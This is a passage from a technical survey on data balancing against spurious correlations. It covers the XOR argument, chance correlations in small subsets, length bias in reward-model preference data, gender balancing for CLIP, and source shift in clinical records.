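Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive. It may then misclassify "not very good", and it has no basis for classifying "good" alone. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that removing every spurious correlation requires balancing pairs of words as well.

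Their other example is the XOR function, which takes two binary inputs and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Each input on its own is uninformative, but together they determine the label. Balancing the pairs would require adding a copy of every example with the opposite label. Each pair would then occur equally often with both labels, so no model could learn the function.

The two examples are the same problem. If "very" and "good" stand for 0 and "not" and "bad" for 1, a phrase is negative exactly when XOR returns 1. The pairs that look spurious in the first table are also the only information about the task, so we can't tell from the counts alone which correlations to remove. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn.

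Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every correlation is desirable. When context is incomplete, people rely on default assumptions, such as the assumption that someone who receives a gift is happy. A dataset that balances out these assumptions prevents a model from learning them. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest training models on richer contexts, including negation and sarcasm, and letting models decline to answer when the context is insufficient.

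Their argument has limits, some of which they acknowledge. It implies that balancing can't be guaranteed to remove all spurious correlations, but balancing can still remove some and improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social biases, where it is reasonable to prevent a model from learning a default. A dataset could also balance out a fact in general but preserve it in context, for example by making a president's name uninformative unless the text mentions the year.

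Another reply is that nobody has to treat every correlation as spurious. Group balancing on Waterbirds targets only the background, not the bird, so it doesn't lead to the XOR problem. But someone has to know which features are irrelevant. Jacob Eisenstein similarly argued in a 2022 paper, which Schwartz and Stanovsky discuss, that identifying harmful correlations takes domain knowledge. The XOR problem is therefore a stronger objection to automatic filtering, which removes whatever examples a model classifies easily, than to balancing a known attribute.

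### Chance correlations in small balanced sets

Subsampling can also create correlations that the full dataset didn't have. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider n positive examples and an irrelevant feature that is present or absent with equal probability. The feature has the same value in all n examples with probability

2 · (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n)

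The factor of 2 is there because the feature can be present in all the positive examples or absent from all of them. With one positive example the probability is 1, and each additional example halves it. It is 1 in 16 with five examples and 1 in 512 with ten.

Even at these odds, a network has enough features for some to match by chance. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features. If all were irrelevant, independent and binary, about four would be constant across ten positive examples.

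Negative examples can expose such a coincidence. A feature that is constant across n positives separates them perfectly from n negatives only if it has the opposite value in every negative, which lowers the probability to 2^(1−2n). An imperfect predictor can still mislead a model. The table gives the expected number of coincidences among 2,048 features, where a feature counts as a predictor whether its presence indicates the positive or the negative class.

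| Examples per class | Constant across the positives | Separates the classes perfectly | Predicts at least 75% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 256 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 128 | 4 | 224 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.004 | 85 |
| 20 | 0.004 | Almost 0 | 4.5 |

Partial coincidences persist longer than perfect ones, which disappear quickly. Real features are neither independent nor binary, so these numbers show only how fast the risk falls. Hackstein and Bender add that negatives help less when the feature is rare among them, as a copyright tag might be.

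In a larger set of N examples, the share of labels that an irrelevant feature matches typically differs from 50% by about 50/√N percentage points. This difference is 0.7 points for the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, 3.3 points for the 224 that remain after group subsampling, and 5.6 points for the 80 UrbanCars images left after balancing both attributes. Oversampling keeps all the Waterbirds images, but the effective sample size is only 652, so the difference is about 2 points.

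Hackstein and Bender tested the effect of extra negatives on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. They took 100 positive examples and made the hospital a spurious attribute, with one value in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. They then varied the number of negatives, using class-balanced batches throughout. Average accuracy over the four groups was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives, rose with moderately more negatives, and fell again with 30 times as many, so discarding negatives to equalise the classes would have lowered accuracy here. But the correlation with the hospital was deliberate, and the smaller sets also had less data for learning the real features, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of chance correlations.

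Redrawing the subset during training should reduce chance correlations in the larger groups, as should averaging models fitted to different subsets, which deep feature reweighting does. Neither method can reduce them in the smallest group, because every subset of Waterbirds contains the same 56 waterbirds on land. If most of those birds happen to face left, most will face left in every subset.

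## Balancing preference data, image and text pairs, and clinical records

Waterbirds is easy to balance because every image has one label and one recorded background. Similar correlations occur in the data used to train chatbots, image search systems and hospital software, but those data are harder to divide into groups.

### Length in preference data

Developers often adapt a language model to people's preferences by first training a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. In the usual formula, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

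1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

and training makes the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. If people's preferred answers tend to be longer, it may simply learn to write more.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied the correlation between length and preference in three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of answers judged by people, Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies from a language model that was told to make one of them worse. Always choosing the longer answer is right for 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. These correlations are weak compared with Waterbirds, where the background rule is right 95% of the time, but the reward models still relied heavily on length. Among eight answers to the same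 prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

Length is easy to measure, so Singhal and colleagues knew the attribute in advance and needed no extra labels. What they had to balance was the difference in length within each pair:

1. Sort the pairs into bins by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer is, in steps of 10 tokens (words or parts of words).
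2. Compare each bin with its opposite, such as "20 tokens longer" with "20 tokens shorter".
3. Discard random pairs from the larger bin until the two are equal.

This keeps at most 89% of WebGPT, 81% of Stack and 74% of RLCD. The table shows the results for this method and for a second one, random pairing.

| | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT length correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack length correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD length correlation |
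|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5 | 0.72 | 70.0 | 0.55 | 80.0 | 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6 | −0.13 | 61.9 | −0.09 | 73.1 | 0.62 |
| Random pairing | 62.5 | 0.35 | 72.6 | 0.37 | 80.0 | 0.43 |

Balancing by length removed most of the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy on WebGPT fell almost to chance. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models had low confidence in their predictions for most training pairs, and that their confident predictions mostly followed length. Without length, the WebGPT model seems to have had little left to learn.

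On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. This may be because helpful replies contain more information, so a model that rewards information also rewards length. Balancing makes length uninformative in the training pairs, but it can't stop a legitimate feature from correlating with length in new answers.

Singhal and colleagues then trained language models with these rewards. On Stack, length balancing reduced the average answer from 257 tokens to 148, and language-model judges preferred the new answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 82 and were preferred only 44% of the time. However, these judges may favour long answers. Models trained with a reward based on length alone beat the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, about the same as those trained with the learned reward (58% and 63%).

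### Pairing answers across prompts

Random pairing labels a prompt's rejected answer as the winner over a preferred answer to a different prompt. Preferred answers are usually longer, so these extra pairs counteract the rule that longer answers win. Adding these pairs reduced the length correlation by a third to a half without lowering accuracy on any of the three datasets.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, developed the idea further. For each prompt they pick two others at random, whose four answers serve as off-topic ones. This gives 14 new pairs:

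- The prompt's preferred answer beats each of the four off-topic answers.
- The prompt's rejected answer also beats each of the four.
- The six possible pairs of off-topic answers are ties.

In the eight pairs with a winner, half of the winners and half of the losers were originally preferred answers, and the rest were originally rejected ones. Any feature of the answer alone, such as length, bold type or a stock opening, is therefore equally common among winners and losers on average, even if nobody identified that feature in advance.

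Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on this mixture removes any effect of such features on the predicted preference. But the mixture still contains the original pairs, and the longer answer is preferred in about 60% of them. A flexible model could learn to use length only when both answers fit the prompt, as they normally do when the model is in use.

They start with 700,000 original pairs and add only some of the new ones. From a random half of the new pairs, they keep those where a first reward model's probability is off by at least 0.2, which brings the final set to 2.4 million pairs. Like Just Train Twice (JTT), this step probably favours pairs where a surface feature misled the first model. That may explain why preferred answers in the final set are shorter on average than rejected ones.

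The gain held on RewardBench, a public benchmark that Liu and colleagues did not build. Average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose 14 points on difficult chat questions but fell 4 points on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in mathematics and code.

Liu and colleagues also compared their reward model with ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length. After a statistical adjustment for length, language models trained with the new reward beat GPT-4 in 52.5% of comparisons, against 48.3% with ODIN and 33.5% with the standard reward. ODIN scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a conversation test (8.39 against 8.31). The new method's advantage over ODIN, which was designed to correct for length, is therefore small, but cross-prompt pairing can also deal with other features. When Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to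 10% of the preferred training answers, their reward model was less likely than the standard one to favour answers with that opening.

### Newer corrections for length

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) compares length-based weighting with a method that weights 74,508 preference pairs by susceptibilities, which estimate how a model responds to small changes in its training data. Length-based weighting gives less weight to pairs with a longer preferred answer and more to pairs with a longer rejected answer. It lowered accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 9.4 points, while susceptibility weighting lowered it by 1.5 points. This result may understate how well length balancing can work, because the length weights were untuned and matched the mean and spread of the susceptibility weights instead of being set to balance length exactly.

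Another approach leaves the training data unchanged and subtracts the part of each reward that length predicts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tests this on five reward models. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116 on one set of prompts and from 0.076 to 0.096 on another. As *One Bias After Another* (2026) explains, only the correlation within a prompt matters when a system picks the best of several answers. Singhal and colleagues' balancing targets this correlation, since it compares answers to the same prompt.

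Length penalties have problems too. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), subtracting a penalty from the reward often failed, and adding one to the language model's training loss shortened answers by only about 6%. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines length-balanced sampling with a penalty. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead generates new answers that vary in the qualities that should matter.

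Length may not be entirely spurious, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Making length completely independent of preference could therefore be the wrong target.

### Several attributes in image and text pairs

CLIP models learn from images paired with captions. They have one network for images and another for captions, and training makes the two networks' outputs similar for matching pairs. Users can then classify an image by comparing it with any text they choose, so there is no fixed set of labels to balance.

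*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses perceived gender as the attribute and occupations as the labels, both inferred from the images and captions. It measures representation bias, which is a difference in how often each gender appears, and association bias, which is a difference in how often an occupation appears with each gender.

Balancing every combination of several attributes and labels would be hopeless, since two yes-or-no attributes and 20 labels make about four million groups. Their method, M4, balances each attribute overall and with each label separately, which takes only 42 conditions in this example. It looks for a weight q between 0 and 1 for each example such that

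|E[q(s − π)]| ≤ ε and |E[q(s − π)y]| ≤ ε′

for every attribute s and label y, where E is the average over the data, π is the attribute's target frequency, and ε and ε′ are small tolerances. Suppose 80 of 100 pilots are men and the target is half. In the second average, each man contributes +0.5q and each woman −0.5q, so the total is zero if men have a quarter of women's weight. M4 then keeps each example with probability q.

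This removed only about 10% of the data, whereas group subsampling removed 95% of Waterbirds. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also argue that memorisation is less of a concern here because the model makes only a few passes over billions of examples.

The researchers trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image and text pairs. Some versions also balanced gender against related concepts, such as "computer" and "briefcase", which a language model suggested. They added these concepts because CLIP might link pilots with men even in balanced data, since cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere.

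Balancing reduced both biases. Adding the related concepts reduced the model's general preference for "man" or "woman" on unrelated images, especially in models that had large representations and were trained on a lot of data. But it left a stronger association between gender and occupation than balancing occupations alone did, probably because M4 couldn't satisfy all the conditions at once.

The timing of balancing also mattered. The general preference for one gender depended mostly on the data used last, even if this was only the final 10% of training. The association between gender and occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. Brief fine-tuning on balanced data can therefore fix the general preference but not the association with occupations.

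Balancing made these models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced this to the examples that M4 discarded, which disproportionately showed people. Most classification benchmarks contain few people, but people appear in more than 40% of the images in COCO, one of the matching benchmarks.

The loss disappeared in a later experiment with a newer model, SigLIP, trained on 10 billion examples after a filter had removed poorly matched captions. Balancing in this experiment included the related concepts.

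| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gender gap for any occupation, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest gender gap for any occupation, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest gender gap for any occupation, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy without extra training | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Correct caption in the top five, COCO | 86.0 | 87.1 |

The gender gap comes from a test in which the model saw a random man and a random woman and chose which one had a given occupation. A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose the same gender 69% of the time, and balancing reduced this to 65%. The reduction in bias held on datasets that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues didn't construct, but a large bias remained. The accuracy improvements are too small to show that balancing makes a model better.

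### Clinical records from different sources

In clinical data, the spurious attribute can be a record's source. Suppose one hospital selects notes likely to mention drug abuse, while another contributes a random sample. A classifier can then learn to recognise the first hospital's abbreviations instead of descriptions of drug abuse. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* calls a later change in this link between source and label "provenance shift".

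The toolkit measures the link as

log α = log₁₀ [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)]

where Y is the label and Z is the source. It subsamples real records to create a chosen value of log α, while keeping both labels and both sources equally common. In the experiments, log α was always −0.6 in training and ranged from −1 to 1 in the tests.

| log α | Positive records at source 1 | Positive records at source 0 | Accuracy of guessing from the source, as learned in training |
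|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| −0.6 (as in training) | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 91% | 9% | 9% |

The toolkit's "worst-group accuracy" appears to be the accuracy on the worse of the two sources, because the reported score falls almost linearly as log α moves away from its training value. If groups were combinations of label and source, as elsewhere in this literature, changing their proportions wouldn't affect the accuracy within any group.

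This pattern follows mostly from arithmetic. If a model correctly classifies 95% of a source's negative records and 40% of its positive ones, its accuracy on that source is 84% when 20% of the records are positive and 51% when 80% are. With these two accuracies for each source, researchers can calculate the effect of a shift without running the full range of tests.

The main comparison uses BERT with log α reversed to 0.6. Each method had 16 random combinations of settings, and the scores are averages over five runs. The first two columns show results for clinical notes from different sources, the third for online text from two sources, and the fourth for clinical notes with the patient's sex as the attribute.

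| Accuracy on the worse source or attribute value | Drug abuse | Death in hospital, by admission route | Hate speech | Death in hospital, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83 | 37 | 51 | 28 |
| Oversampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 46 |
| Subsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 51 |
| Group DRO | 84 | 36 | 50 | 28 |
| JTT | 87 | 38 | 49 | 28 |
| Learning from Failure | 77 | 45 | 49 | 32 |

Resampling gave the most consistent gains, and subsampling did at least as well as oversampling despite discarding 60% of the training records. But even the resampled models did not score far enough above the 50% expected from random guessing to be of much use for predicting death in hospital.

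The comparison doesn't include plain loss weighting with fixed weights. The methods in the last three rows of the table weight or repeat examples adaptively, but the results may not be a fair test of them. The toolkit's formula for Group DRO weights whole sources instead of combinations of source and label, which leaves the correlation intact. The settings for every method were also chosen using validation data with the same correlation as the training data, which makes it hard to choose a model that ignores the source.

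The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a model ranks positive records above negative ones. On the three datasets with different sources, subsampling raised it from 0.69 to 0.76 when records from both sources were ranked together. When each source was ranked separately, it was 0.74 with ordinary training and 0.73 with subsampling. Subsampling therefore mainly stopped the model from scoring one source's records higher than the other's, and didn't make it better at recognising positive records within a source.

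The attribute was known in advance in all these tests, because the toolkit needs the source of every training and validation record. The records are real, but the toolkit created the shifts by subsampling, so the results don't show whether the gains would hold when a hospital's patients or procedures actually change. The tests also reverse the correlation in only one direction. Balancing by source could leave a second misleading attribute in place, as in Schrouff and colleagues' experiment with the green cross.

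Many clinical attributes are also harder to balance than two sources. Subsampling would keep very little data for an attribute with hundreds of values, such as rare conditions or medicines. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes continuous attributes, such as pollution levels or how much a patient smokes, as an open problem. Dividing them into bins, as Singhal and colleagues did with length, partly solves this, but each bin needs enough records with each label.
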